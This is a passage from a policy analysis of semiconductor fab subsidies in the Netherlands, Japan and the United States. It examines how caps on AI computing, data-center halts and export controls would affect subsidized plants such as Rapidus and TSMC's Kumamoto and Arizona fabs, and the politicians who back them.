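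Dutch ministers defended ASML in negotiations over which machines the export rules would cover, and in August 2024 Prime Minister Dick Schoof said he would consider ASML's economic interests when deciding on further limits. But they accepted most of the restrictions. In March 2024 the government had also announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and other needs around Eindhoven, to keep the chip industry there. The Dutch government was paying to keep ASML in the country while limiting what it could sell, much as Washington combined CHIPS awards with export controls.

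This counts against the idea that governments supporting chip companies will also protect their sales. But the restrictions cost ASML less than they might have. China's share of its machine sales rose from 29% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, as Chinese companies bought machines that were still allowed, and customers elsewhere also wanted more machines. A strict cap on AI computing would reduce orders from the customers ASML has relied on to replace lost Chinese sales. The Netherlands might resist such a cap much harder, especially without an ally pressing it to agree.

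The Dutch export limits on ASML came out of talks between Washington and The Hague, and the other member states never voted on them. The Court of Auditors notes that such negotiations often take place between individual governments. A blocking minority in the Council cannot stop a policy that reaches European companies through these talks.

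## Japan's support for TSMC in Kumamoto and Rapidus in Hokkaido

Japan subsidizes fabs from its national budget, as the United States does, but it has put most of the money into a few very large regional projects. TSMC has one plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, and is building a second. In Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, the government is backing Rapidus, a company that Japanese businesses set up in 2022 to make leading-edge chips. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has led every government since the program began, so control of the program has never passed to a rival party.

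### How the government pays

Japan subsidizes large fabs under a law that originally promoted 5G mobile networks. Since an amendment took effect in March 2022, the economy minister has been able to approve a company's plan for an advanced chip plant. NEDO, the state agency that handles the grants, then reimburses the company for up to half of the cost. The economy ministry's *経済産業省における半導体政策の動向について* (2026), a briefing on chip policy, lists seven approved plans. Each company must keep producing for at least ten years.

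A separate law on economic security covers older kinds of chip, chipmaking equipment and materials, usually at about a third of the cost.

Rapidus gets most of its public money through research contracts. In 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing to also let the government buy shares in companies like Rapidus. Rapidus (2026) announced that an agency under the economy ministry had made the first investment.

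In November 2024 the cabinet adopted a framework to support AI and chips with at least ¥10 trillion (about $63 billion) by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion is for grants and research contracts, and the rest is for share purchases, loan guarantees and similar financing. The Diet still votes on the money in each year's budget.

Companies can also claim a tax credit of ¥4,000 to ¥29,000 for each wafer they make and sell, according to the ministry's October 2025 briefing. Unlike the Section 48D credit, it shrinks when a company's sales fall, which gives companies an extra reason to oppose policies that lower demand for chips. But the credit covers microcontrollers, power chips, image sensors and other analog chips, so a cap on AI computing would barely affect it.

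### Three prefectures with most of the money

The table shows the maximum public support that the government had committed by October 2026. The figures for Rapidus's research funding come from Arab News, those for its share sales from the ministry's June 2026 report, and those for the Tower grant from Jiji Press's *Japan to Provide Up to 159 B. Yen in Aid* (2026). The ministry's briefing lists the other amounts.

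| Recipient | Place | Maximum support | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus | Chitose, Hokkaido | ¥2,604 billion | 49% |
| TSMC, two plants | Kikuyo, Kumamoto | ¥1,208 billion | 23% |
| Micron | Higashihiroshima, Hiroshima | ¥713 billion | 13% |
| Kioxia and its American partner | Yokkaichi, Mie; Kitakami, Iwate | ¥243 billion | 5% |
| Tower | Uozu, Toyama; Myoko, Niigata | ¥159 billion | 3% |
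| 26 smaller projects | At least 20 prefectures | ¥426 billion | 8% |

The total is about ¥5.4 trillion, or $34 billion, which is close to the total for CHIPS awards, though Japan has little more than a third of the American population. The figure for Micron excludes ¥36 billion for research that TrendForce's *Japan Pledged JPY 536 Billion to Micron, Escalating Global Semiconductor Subsidy Race* (2025) included.

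Hokkaido, Kumamoto and Hiroshima have 85% of the money. If the money for projects in several prefectures is split equally among them, the effective number of prefectures is 3.2, compared with 4.0 for American states and 2.9 for EU countries. These figures somewhat overstate Hokkaido's share, because Rapidus has spent some of its research money elsewhere. It sent about 150 engineers to work with IBM in Albany, New York.

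At least 26 of the 47 prefectures have a project. As in the United States and Europe, small grants account for most of the geographic spread. They include ¥75 billion for silicon wafers in Saga and ¥0.9 billion for a plant in Fukui that makes plates for polishing machines.

Rapidus's share of public support will probably grow. The economy ministry wants to buy another ¥400 billion of the company's stock by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), and expects to provide about ¥300 billion more for research. Those sums would bring public support for Rapidus to about ¥3.3 trillion.

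### Who chose the sites

The companies chose the sites, and the ministry decided which projects to subsidize. TSMC built in Kikuyo, next to a Sony plant that makes image sensors. Sony and the car-parts maker Denso, two likely customers, took minority stakes in the TSMC subsidiary. The area also had plenty of clean groundwater and an existing chip industry. Micron and Kioxia received grants for sites where they already had fabs.

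Hokkaido had a much smaller chip industry. Rapidus chose Chitose in February 2023 because it had a large site, water, a nearby airport and the prospect of renewable power. Governor Naomichi Suzuki had lobbied for the plant. The ministry now plans to put a shared research center for the newest chip-printing machines in Chitose too, and hopes to open it in fiscal 2029.

Miyagi, in the northeast, lost a planned fab despite local support. In October 2023 the financial group SBI and the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip chose the village of Ohira for a plant that would mainly serve carmakers. They expected up to ¥140 billion in subsidies. Powerchip withdrew in September 2024, saying the government wanted it to guarantee at least ten years of production, which it could not do. The ministry could have relaxed this condition to bring a large project to another region, but it did not. As with Intel's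 withdrawal from Magdeburg, local politicians could do little once the company no longer wanted to build.

TSMC has also changed its plans for its second Kumamoto plant, where it had intended to process 48,000 wafers a month with 6- and 12-nanometer technology. In October 2026 the ministry approved a switch to 3-nanometer chips, starting with 6,000 wafers a month. According to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), TSMC made the change because it expected more demand from AI. Production should begin in December 2028, and the plant's final size will depend on how much the government pays.

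TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto makes chips on mature nodes suited to cars and cameras, but its second will give the prefecture a much larger stake in AI. Micron's latest grant, which supports high-bandwidth memory, does the same for Hiroshima.

### What the regions have gained

Wang (2026) reported in *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* that Kyushu's chip production rose by about 60% after TSMC announced its first plant, but that local companies captured only a limited share of the new spending. By November 2024, 86 companies had announced plans to move to Kumamoto or expand there. The economy ministry counted 52 related investments by small and medium-sized firms across all seven prefectures on the island. These investments totaled just over ¥84 billion, equal to 7% of the maximum grants for TSMC's two plants.

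Forecasts for Kumamoto are much larger. Kyushu Financial Group, a local banking company, predicted that the electronics industry would add ¥5.6 trillion to the prefecture's economy over ten years, close to Kumamoto's normal annual output. It also predicted 10,700 jobs and an increase of ¥380,000 a year in pay per worker. These figures cover Sony, Mitsubishi Electric and others as well as TSMC. Even if TSMC's grants were responsible for all 10,700 jobs, each job would cost about ¥113 million, or $700,000, in grants. The estimate for Arizona, which includes construction workers, was roughly $400,000 per job.

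The town of Kikuyo's tax revenue rose after TSMC arrived, and in April 2025 it made lunches free at its eight elementary and junior high schools. Parents can easily connect the free lunches to the plant, but they may credit TSMC or the mayor rather than the distant ministry that provided the grant.

Land prices near the plants have also jumped. In the government's 2024 land-price survey, the price of a commercial site in Ozu, next to Kikuyo, rose 33%, the most of any commercial site in Japan. A site in Chitose had the largest increase the next year, at 49%. Landowners gain from this, but tenants and businesses that want to expand have to pay more. 顏 (2026) reported in *台積電為熊本帶錢潮！「2額外隱憂」浮現 中小企業哀哀叫* that populations near the Kumamoto plant were growing and that small businesses were complaining.

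Groundwater is the most sensitive local issue. The city of Kumamoto gets all its tap water from underground, and TSMC expected its first plant to take about 3.1 million tons a year. In 2023 the prefecture tightened its guidelines to ask large users to replace as much groundwater as they take, for example by paying farmers to flood their fields. Traffic congestion is a problem for both TSMC and its neighbors, and the company's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2025 that it had delayed the second plant.

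Concentrating plants in Kumamoto also carries a physical risk. An earthquake interrupted production there in the summer of 2026, although TSMC's subsidiary had returned to normal operations by early August (Chiang, 2026, *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*). Plants in different regions are less likely to stop at the same time, which is a reason unrelated to votes for spreading them out.

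Hokkaido's gains are still mostly construction work and expectations, because Rapidus plans to begin mass production only in the second half of fiscal 2027.

### A coalition inside one party

Akira Amari, a former economy minister, founded the LDP's semiconductor league in May 2021 to press for a national chip strategy. Former prime ministers Shinzo Abe and Taro Aso became its senior advisers. Amari represented Kanagawa, Abe Yamaguchi and Aso Fukuoka. None of these prefectures got one of the large fab subsidies, so local benefits do not easily explain their support for the program. They resemble the Republican senators who voted for the CHIPS Act but whose states got no plant.

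Amari lost his seat in October 2024, less than a month before the cabinet adopted the ¥10 trillion framework. The economy ministry's support has been steadier. Its officials negotiate with companies and approve the plants, but the finance ministry must agree to the budget. The request for more Rapidus shares became public at a meeting of the finance minister's advisory council.

Governors support plants in their own regions. Kumamoto's governor, Takashi Kimura, called TSMC's 3-nanometer plan encouraging, and his prefecture is adding a semiconductor faculty to its university, as 도 (2026) reported in *TSMC 유치한 구마모토, 반도체 학부 신설…글로벌 큰손 끌어들이는 日 반도체*. Business federations in Kyushu and Hokkaido help promote their regions as chip centers. The ministry has also helped organize companies, universities and local officials into training groups in seven regions, so places without a fab have some part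 in the policy.

The industry wants the subsidies to go to more kinds of company. The electronics industry association JEITA (2025) wrote that the government had concentrated on advanced logic and now needed to strengthen memory, sensors, power chips, equipment and materials. JEITA's *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026) described officials, politicians, companies, banks and universities as united behind the policy. JEITA represents companies that benefit, so it has reason to emphasize unity, but its earlier complaint shows disagreement about who should get the money.

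In April 2025, Japan passed a law that allowed the state to invest in Rapidus. The LDP and its partner, Komeito, had won only 215 of the 465 lower-house seats in the October 2024 election, 18 short of a majority, so some members of other parties must have supported the law or at least abstained. The Japanese Communist Party opposed it, objecting to so much public money for one company. The law's passage is some evidence of cross-party acceptance, although a minority government bargains with other parties over many bills at once.

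Support for chips continued after Komeito left the government in October 2025, when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister and the LDP made a new agreement with the Japan Innovation Party. Takaichi made AI and semiconductors one of 17 strategic fields, and the government planned to spend about ¥1.24 trillion on AI and chips in the fiscal 2026 budget, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget*. In February 2026, Takaichi told the lower house that such investment would anchor regional industrial clusters.

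The supporters of Japan's program are mostly a ministry, the leaders of one party, and the companies and regions they work with, so "bipartisan coalition" describes them poorly. The program has survived three changes of prime minister and a change of coalition partner, but no party with different views has yet taken power and had to decide whether to keep it.

Party discipline makes wide geographic spread less important in the Diet than in Congress. Diet members nearly always vote with their party, so LDP leaders do not have to win a majority one district at a time. They can pay for a few giant projects if the ministries and party leaders agree. They also do not seem to be simply rewarding their own voters. In the 2024 election the main opposition party won nine of Hokkaido's 12 districts, including the one that contains Chitose, and the government later increased its support for Rapidus.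 According to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026), the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has also praised an American chip project that Japan will finance, although the project gives no Japanese district a plant.

A program like this could be easier to cut if LDP leaders changed their minds, because relatively few members would have a large local project to defend. The state's growing ownership of Rapidus makes cuts less likely.

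### Who will buy Rapidus's chips?

Critics of Rapidus doubt that it can find enough customers. Before TSMC arrived, Japan's most advanced logic fabs made chips at about 40 nanometers, and Rapidus intends to start at 2. TSMC is already making 2-nanometer chips and has long worked with the companies that buy them. A customer that moves to Rapidus risks delays and defective chips, and may have to redesign its product.

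Rapidus's expected costs have also risen, from roughly ¥5 trillion to about ¥7 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). The company hopes to raise ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and at least ¥2 trillion from banks, with government guarantees for some of the loans. In February 2026, 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, more than the ¥130 billion the ministry had expected but only a sixth of the ¥1 trillion target. Taxpayers have committed about 94% of the money so far, counting research contracts and shares together.

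Rapidus's supporters can cite technical progress. In July 2025 the company announced that it had made working 2-nanometer transistors in Chitose, and outside experts reviewed its work before the ministry approved the fiscal 2026 research funding. To run a profitable fab, however, Rapidus must also produce large numbers of complete chips with few defects.

Rapidus also plans to compete on speed. Many fabs process wafers in batches at some steps, but Rapidus will process them one at a time throughout and use data from each step to correct problems sooner. This could suit customers who need small quantities of specialized chips quickly. The government is helping to create such customers by paying for chip designs, including some for 2-nanometer chips that Rapidus would make. This may bring Rapidus its first customer, but orders that depend on subsidies are weak evidence of market demand.

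More broadly, the ministry responds that the world will need another supplier. Its briefing includes Rapidus's own 2025 forecast that demand for 2-nanometer chips will exceed supply by roughly 10% to 30% in 2030. The ministry says other analyses found similar gaps. AI data centers account for much of the expected growth in demand.

Under this forecast, Rapidus is especially vulnerable to a cap on AI computing. If TSMC had spare capacity, most buyers would have little reason to try a new company. A modest fall in orders might therefore hurt Rapidus much more than TSMC, and the Japanese government would lose money as a Rapidus shareholder.

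The government has tried to limit its influence over Rapidus while the company is doing well. Its voting rights are normally capped at 11.5% but could rise to 60% if the company gets into trouble, The Nation reported. The government also has a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). Akazawa calls Rapidus a national project that "must succeed". Ministers will find it hard to stop paying if Rapidus fails to attract customers.

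The government is also trying to increase demand for chips. In JIPDEC's *令和8年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2026), an economy ministry official describes a cycle in which wider use of AI raises demand for computing and chips, which makes better AI possible. Takaichi told the lower house that the government would expand investment in AI and chips together. A cap on AI computing would conflict with this policy, as it would with the EU's proposed Chips Act 2.0. Because the national government itself has adopted the goal of expanding both industries, the conflict would exist regardless of how many districts have a fab.

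### Export controls in 2023

Japan has restricted sales by some of the companies it wants to strengthen. In March 2023, after American pressure, the government announced that exporters would need licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The rules, which took effect that July, made exporting to China harder than exporting to 42 friendly countries and territories, though they did not name China. Tokyo Electron, Screen and Nikon were among the companies affected.

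The equipment makers complied without major public opposition. Several expected little effect on their earnings, and they were largely right. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in fiscal 2022 to more than 40% in fiscal 2023, as Chinese chipmakers bought equipment that the rules still allowed. China's share of ASML's sales also rose.

Kumamoto had a direct interest in these rules. Tokyo Electron has a large site in Koshi, next to Kikuyo, that makes machines for coating wafers before a circuit pattern is printed on them. The rules covered the most advanced of these machines, but no prominent Kumamoto politician seems to have campaigned against the rules. At the time, the region was celebrating TSMC's arrival, and Tokyo Electron was expanding in Koshi.

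This is weak evidence against the idea that politicians from chip regions automatically defend chip companies' sales, because the companies lost so little. The controls also applied to equipment, so they did not reduce orders for the chips TSMC would make in Kumamoto. A strict cap on AI computing would reduce such orders, and Rapidus has no older products it could sell to make up for the loss.

Resistance might also be hard to see, because an LDP member who dislikes a government policy has more to gain from talking privately with the economy ministry than from giving a speech against the party. Japanese officials also negotiate for their companies. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands after months of talks. If the United States asked Japan to join a cap on AI computing, the strongest objections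 would probably come from the economy ministry during the negotiations, before members from Kumamoto or Chitose had a vote.

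## Which policies would lower chip demand and which fabs would lose

A fab's local defenders have an economic reason to fight a policy that lowers chip demand only if it would reduce the fab's orders. Some of these policies would barely affect chip purchases, and some subsidized fabs sell so little to AI companies that even a strict cap would do them almost no direct harm.

### What each policy would cut

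| Policy | What it limits | Chips it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI training runs | Computing used to build any one AI model | AI processors and high-bandwidth memory, if companies have no other use for them |
| Cap on total AI computing | All AI computing by a company or in a country | The same chips, plus the ordinary processors, memory and network chips in AI servers |
| Halt to data-center building | New data centers, often whatever their purpose | Every chip in a new server, plus power chips for the building |
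| Tax on computing | Use or purchase of computing, by raising its price | Depends on what the government taxes |
| Export ban on chips | Sales to certain countries | Usually advanced AI processors and their memory |
| Export ban on chipmaking equipment | Sales of machines to foreign fabs | None directly |

A cap on the size of training runs would probably reduce chip purchases the least. A company that can't do one very large run can still use the same chips for smaller experiments or to answer its users' requests. It would buy fewer chips only if it had wanted many of them solely for the largest runs.

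A cap on total AI computing is harder to get around and affects more kinds of chip. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C. C. Wei said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were reviving demand for central processors in data centers. Intel and AMD sell these general-purpose chips, so a total cap would affect Intel even though Nvidia dominates the market for AI processors.

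A halt to data-center building could also stop projects for ordinary cloud services, but owners of existing data centers could keep replacing old chips with new ones. Chipmakers would react quickly. Wei said TSMC checks the construction progress of its customers' data centers, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

The effect of a tax depends on how buyers respond to price. If the tax raises the cost of AI computing by t percent, and buyers cut their purchases by e percent for each 1% increase in cost, then

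fall in AI demand ≈ e × t

If the price elasticity of chip demand is 0.8, a 10% price increase lowers demand by about 8%. This elasticity is hard to estimate because spending on AI has grown so fast despite high prices. The effect on fabs also depends on the type of tax. A tax on data centers' electricity would make efficient chips more attractive, and TSMC says its coming 1.4-nanometer process will use 25% to 30% less power than its 2-nanometer process at the same speed. Such a tax could reduce the total number of chips sold and still help the fabs that make the newest ones.

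An export ban on chips costs a fab little if customers in other countries are waiting for the same products. Export bans on chipmaking equipment reduce orders for companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, but may help subsidized fabs by holding back Chinese competitors.

The effect of every policy in the table also depends on how many countries take part. Under an American cap, data centers in other countries could still buy chips made in Phoenix, so an international agreement would hurt American fabs much more than a law passed by Congress alone.

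### How much each plant depends on AI

Chipmakers generally report sales by market for the whole company, not for each plant, and even the company-wide figures give only a wide range for AI's share. AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the calculations in AI, brought in a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's 2025 revenue, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The broader category of high-performance computing brought in 58%. That category's share had reached 66% by the second quarter of 2026, compared with 22% for smartphones and 4% for cars.

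The share that depends on AI lies between the two measures, because high-performance computing includes other chips in AI servers but also processors for ordinary computers.

The share is probably rising fast. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, and its total revenue by about 25% a year. If AI accelerators were 18% of revenue in 2025 and those rates held from then on, their share in 2029 would be

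18% × (1.57 / 1.25)⁴ ≈ 45%

In July Wei declined to give a new number but said AI growth looked stronger than in the earlier forecast. A cap passed in 2029 would therefore threaten much more of TSMC's business than the same cap passed today.

The Arizona site may differ from the company as a whole. Its first fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). AMD has tested server processors made there and plans to make its next generation on the site's 2-nanometer line. The Apple chip count doesn't show what share of the wafers Apple takes, because phone and watch chips are much smaller than AI processors.

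The ratings below are rough judgments based on what each plant makes or will make.

| Company and main sites | Main products | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory | Very high |
| Micron, Boise and Clay | Memory for servers, computers and phones | High |
| TSMC, Phoenix | Processors for AI, servers and phones | High and rising |
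| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Leading-edge chips for other companies | Medium, and depends on a few customers |
| Intel, Arizona, Oregon, Ohio and New Mexico | Processors for computers and servers, packaging | Medium |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | Chips for cars, phones and industry | Low but rising |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman, Texas, and Lehi, Utah | Analog and control chips for industry and cars | Low |

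SK Hynix has the least room to adjust because nearly all high-bandwidth memory goes next to AI processors. Micron has more flexibility because it can use many of the same wafers for other customers. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of the same basic kind of memory used in laptops.

Tesla, the best-known customer for Samsung's Taylor fab, wants AI chips mainly for cars and robots. A cap on data centers might not apply to those chips, so which plants would lose from a law depends partly on what it counts as AI computing.

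Intel still sells a lot of PC processors, but AI is becoming more important to its business. In September 2025 it agreed to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. It may also get AI packaging work that TSMC has no room for. Asked about Intel's competing packaging technology, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed the alternative. Orders that come to Intel because TSMC is full would probably be among the first to disappear under a cap.

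GlobalFoundries is moving part of its award toward data-center technology, but its planned Malta fabs will mainly serve other markets. Texas Instruments sells some power chips for servers, though most of its business is in other markets.

TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix, which have a direct interest in AI demand, hold about half of the CHIPS award money, mostly for plants in Arizona, New York, Idaho and Indiana. That interest is large in dollars but concentrated in a few states. The interest in subsidies is broader because Texas Instruments and the small suppliers share it.

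### Putting numbers on the harm

A simple formula gives a plant's exposure to a policy that lowers AI demand:

lost output = s × f × (1 − a)

Here s is the share of the plant's output sold for AI, f is the fall in AI demand, and a is the part of the freed capacity that other buyers take up.

As an illustration, suppose that a plant sells 70% of its output for AI, AI demand falls by 30%, and other buyers take up half of the freed capacity:

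0.70 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.50) = 10.5%

A plant that sells only 5% for AI loses far less under the same assumptions:

0.05 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.75%

A 10.5% loss could mean canceled overtime, a hiring freeze or layoffs. Normal changes in the car market would easily hide a loss of 0.75%. For TSMC as a whole, the same calculation gives a loss of 2.7% if it includes only AI accelerators (assuming their share is 18%) and 9.9% if it includes all high-performance computing.

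Plants differ a lot in how easily they could replace lost orders. TSMC can shift some of its capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes, which its phone and computer customers also use. Lost orders would be much harder to replace at a plant that packages only high-bandwidth memory.

The formula counts output, which matters to workers, but shareholders care about price as well. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's was about 68%. At an 86% margin, a memory chip that sells for $100 costs $14 to make. If the price fell by half, the margin would still be 72%:

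1 − 14/50 = 72%

The company would have strong reason to keep the fab running, so most workers could keep their jobs even as shareholders lost a lot of money. A memory maker might therefore oppose a cap much more strongly than the residents of the town around its fab would.

### A cap would first shorten the queue

The formula assumes that a plant has just enough orders to fill it, but in 2026 customers wanted more leading-edge chips than TSMC could make. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that TSMC's fabs were running at 96.6% of capacity. Wei said that the gap between demand and supply was "so big" and that demand should stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether there would be a dip before then.

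Suppose the plant that sells 70% for AI can make 100 units a month and has orders for 120. Of those orders, 84 are for AI and 36 are for other uses. AI demand could fall by almost 24% before the plant had any idle capacity:

20 / 84 = 23.8%

If AI demand fell by 30%, AI orders would drop from 84 to about 59, leaving total orders at about 95. The plant would have about five units of spare capacity, and if other buyers took half of that capacity, its output would fall by 2.6% instead of 10.5%. These numbers are also illustrations, but they show how much a shortage protects a plant that is already running.

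Actual demand may be lower than it appears, because customers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need. Wei told analysts that he believes each customer is truthful but that their combined forecasts are too high, so TSMC plans for less than the total. If a cap persuaded customers that they no longer had to compete for capacity, some of the exaggerated demand would disappear too.

Mature-node plants have less protection. Wei said that demand for mature-node chips was "not that strong" outside a few products such as power-management chips and image sensors. But these plants also need less protection, because they sell far less to AI companies.

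### Who would gain from cheaper memory

AI data centers have made memory scarce for other buyers. The Congressional Research Service cites a January 2026 CNBC report in which a chip-industry executive expected the shortage to last through 2027.

Makers of phones, computers and cars could therefore gain from lower AI demand. Memory companies would have spare wafers for ordinary memory, and each wafer yields considerably more of it than of high-bandwidth memory. The shift would take time because they would have to adjust production lines and AI customers have already signed contracts. Carmakers would probably gain less than phone makers because memory is a smaller part of a car's price, though a missing chip can still stop car production.

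Cheaper memory would also bring some orders back to the fabs. In January TSMC warned that rising component prices might hurt its consumer markets, and by July it said that those prices and an uncertain economy were hurting them. If phone makers could afford more memory, they would build more phones and need more processors from TSMC. The share of freed capacity that other buyers take up, a, would then rise as AI demand fell, making the loss smaller than if a were fixed.

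A mature-node plant's output might even rise overall. Suppose the plant that directly loses 0.75% of its output gets 60% of its sales from makers of phones, computers and cars. If cheaper memory let those customers raise production by 2%, the plant would gain 1.2%, for a net gain of 0.45%.

This could divide the fab-subsidy coalition. Carmakers and AI companies both belonged to the groups that asked Congress in May 2026 to extend the Section 48D credit, but they compete for memory chips, so a cap could help one and hurt the other. Even within Texas, Samsung and Texas Instruments might want different policies for their fabs.

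Phone makers and carmakers might still not campaign for a cap. They could ask for more memory fabs instead, which would lower prices without antagonizing their chip suppliers, and some of them also sell AI products. But the shortage makes it much harder to claim that everyone in the chip business would lose from one.

### Fabs that companies have not built yet

A cap is much more likely to seriously harm future plants than existing ones. Companies build fabs for the customers they expect several years later, so a policy can stop a new fab from being built even while every existing one is full.

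TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how far schedules can move. TSMC (2022) planned to start making 3-nanometer chips there in 2026. In January 2024 it delayed production by at least a year, citing uncertainty about its CHIPS award among other reasons, and the date later slipped to 2028. Two years after the first delay, TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because of strong demand. American customers had urged the company to speed up, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC set the start of production for the third quarter of 2027.

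Uncertainty about public money helped slow the project. Customer demand then sped it up, but the new date is still later than the original one.

The later fabs are at earlier stages. Chen reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) that TSMC planned to move equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and had begun preparing the site for the fourth. Work on the fifth started on December 4, but it has no public production date. When analysts asked about the timing of the extra $100 billion announced in July, Wei said the schedule "will depend on the market situation".

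Intel expected to deliver chips from its project in New Albany, Ohio, in 2025, but it later postponed the opening to 2030, partly because of weak demand.

Work has since picked up. Hess (2026) reported in *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* that Intel was paying overtime bonuses in August 2026 to help finish the complex by 2031. Later that month, Vugrincic (2026) reported in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* that the company called the site a "critical part" of its long-term plans but was still adjusting the timeline to customer demand. By October workers had installed a major steel truss. EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026) gave completion dates of 2030 for the first factory and 2031 for the second.

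Intel faced weak demand and had also fallen behind TSMC in technology. It may also have cut too far. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. A company that underestimates demand can therefore leave a town without a plant even if customers later appear.

A modest fall in expected demand can cancel a large share of new construction. Suppose chipmakers have 100 units of leading-edge capacity today and expect to need 200 in six years, so they plan to build 100 more. A cap that lowers the future need by 30%, from 200 to 140, leaves only 40 to build:

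1 − 40/100 = 60%

The existing fabs stay full, but 60% of the planned construction disappears. The size of the loss depends on the cap's design. A cap that held AI computing at its current level might stop most new leading-edge fabs, while some would still be needed if the cap only slowed growth.

Executives might also delay a fab while Congress was still debating a cap, if they thought one was likely before the fab reached high-volume production. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a technology like the 1.4-nanometer process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production.

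It is harder to predict which country would lose the canceled plants. TSMC was planning 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later, so on cost alone it would have good reason to cut its American plans first.

Wei attributed the extra $100 billion for Arizona to demand from American customers. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) instead credits the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January. If the trade deal matters as much as the department suggests, TSMC might keep building in Phoenix and cut elsewhere if chip demand falls, to avoid a dispute with the US government.

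If TSMC did slow down in Phoenix, construction workers would lose work before the people who run the machines, because builders need a new project each time they finish one. Their unions could be the most effective local opponents of a cap, since union leaders near the Ford battery plants were unusually aware of how much federal policy mattered.

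## How US fab-state politicians have treated limits on chip demand

Since 2025, politicians from fab states have had several chances to take a side on limits to chip sales. Export controls are the main limit already in force, and bills to tighten them have advanced furthest in Congress. Proposals to halt data-center construction have drawn more attention, but neither chamber seems to have held a floor vote on one.

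### The chip industry's warning

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the GAIN AI Act, which would make sellers of advanced AI chips serve American customers before Chinese ones. Supporters got it into the Senate's draft of the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone.

Under the September draft, a company that wanted to export an advanced chip had to certify that no American customer was waiting for it, or the government would normally refuse the license. Neuffer (2025), in *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act*, told the leaders of both parties that no company could meet this test. Anyone in the United States could block an export indefinitely by expressing interest in the chips, and the ordinary months-long wait for a made-to-order chip might count as a backlog. The rules would also cover chips for gaming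 consoles and sales to more than 140 countries for which exporters had not needed licenses.

John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote in the letter that the bill would "irreparably harm global demand for U.S. chips" and threaten chip companies' U.S. investments, because those companies pay for new American plants partly out of foreign sales. The industry, at least, does connect limits on demand with fabs. But the association's members include chip designers such as Nvidia as well as fab owners, so the letter doesn't show how worried the fab owners themselves were.

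One of the letter's recipients was Chuck Schumer of New York, who led the Senate Democrats when they passed the CHIPS Act and whose state has 14% of the award money. Two months later, Schumer joined Banks in introducing the GAIN AI Act as a separate bill. MeriTalk reported that Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania joined them. Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that Banks had meanwhile made the text stricter over Nvidia's objections.

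The Senate passed its defense bill with the GAIN AI Act included on October 9, 2025, as CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* noted. Senators voted on the whole bill, so the result is weak evidence of their individual views on chip exports. The White House was already working against the act. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had urged Senate Republicans to drop it. The final defense package left it out.

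Fab owners deserve little of the credit for that. Nvidia, which designs AI processors but owns no fabs, ran the most visible campaign. Banks later said that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Because the White House, Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association all opposed it, there is no way to tell how much the warning about American plants contributed.

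### Three more bills and their sponsors

Banks and several allies returned in 2026 with three bills. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills, reports the House committee votes on two of them. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) and FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, name the main Senate sponsors.

| Bill | What it would do | Main Senate sponsors | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
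|---|---|---|---|
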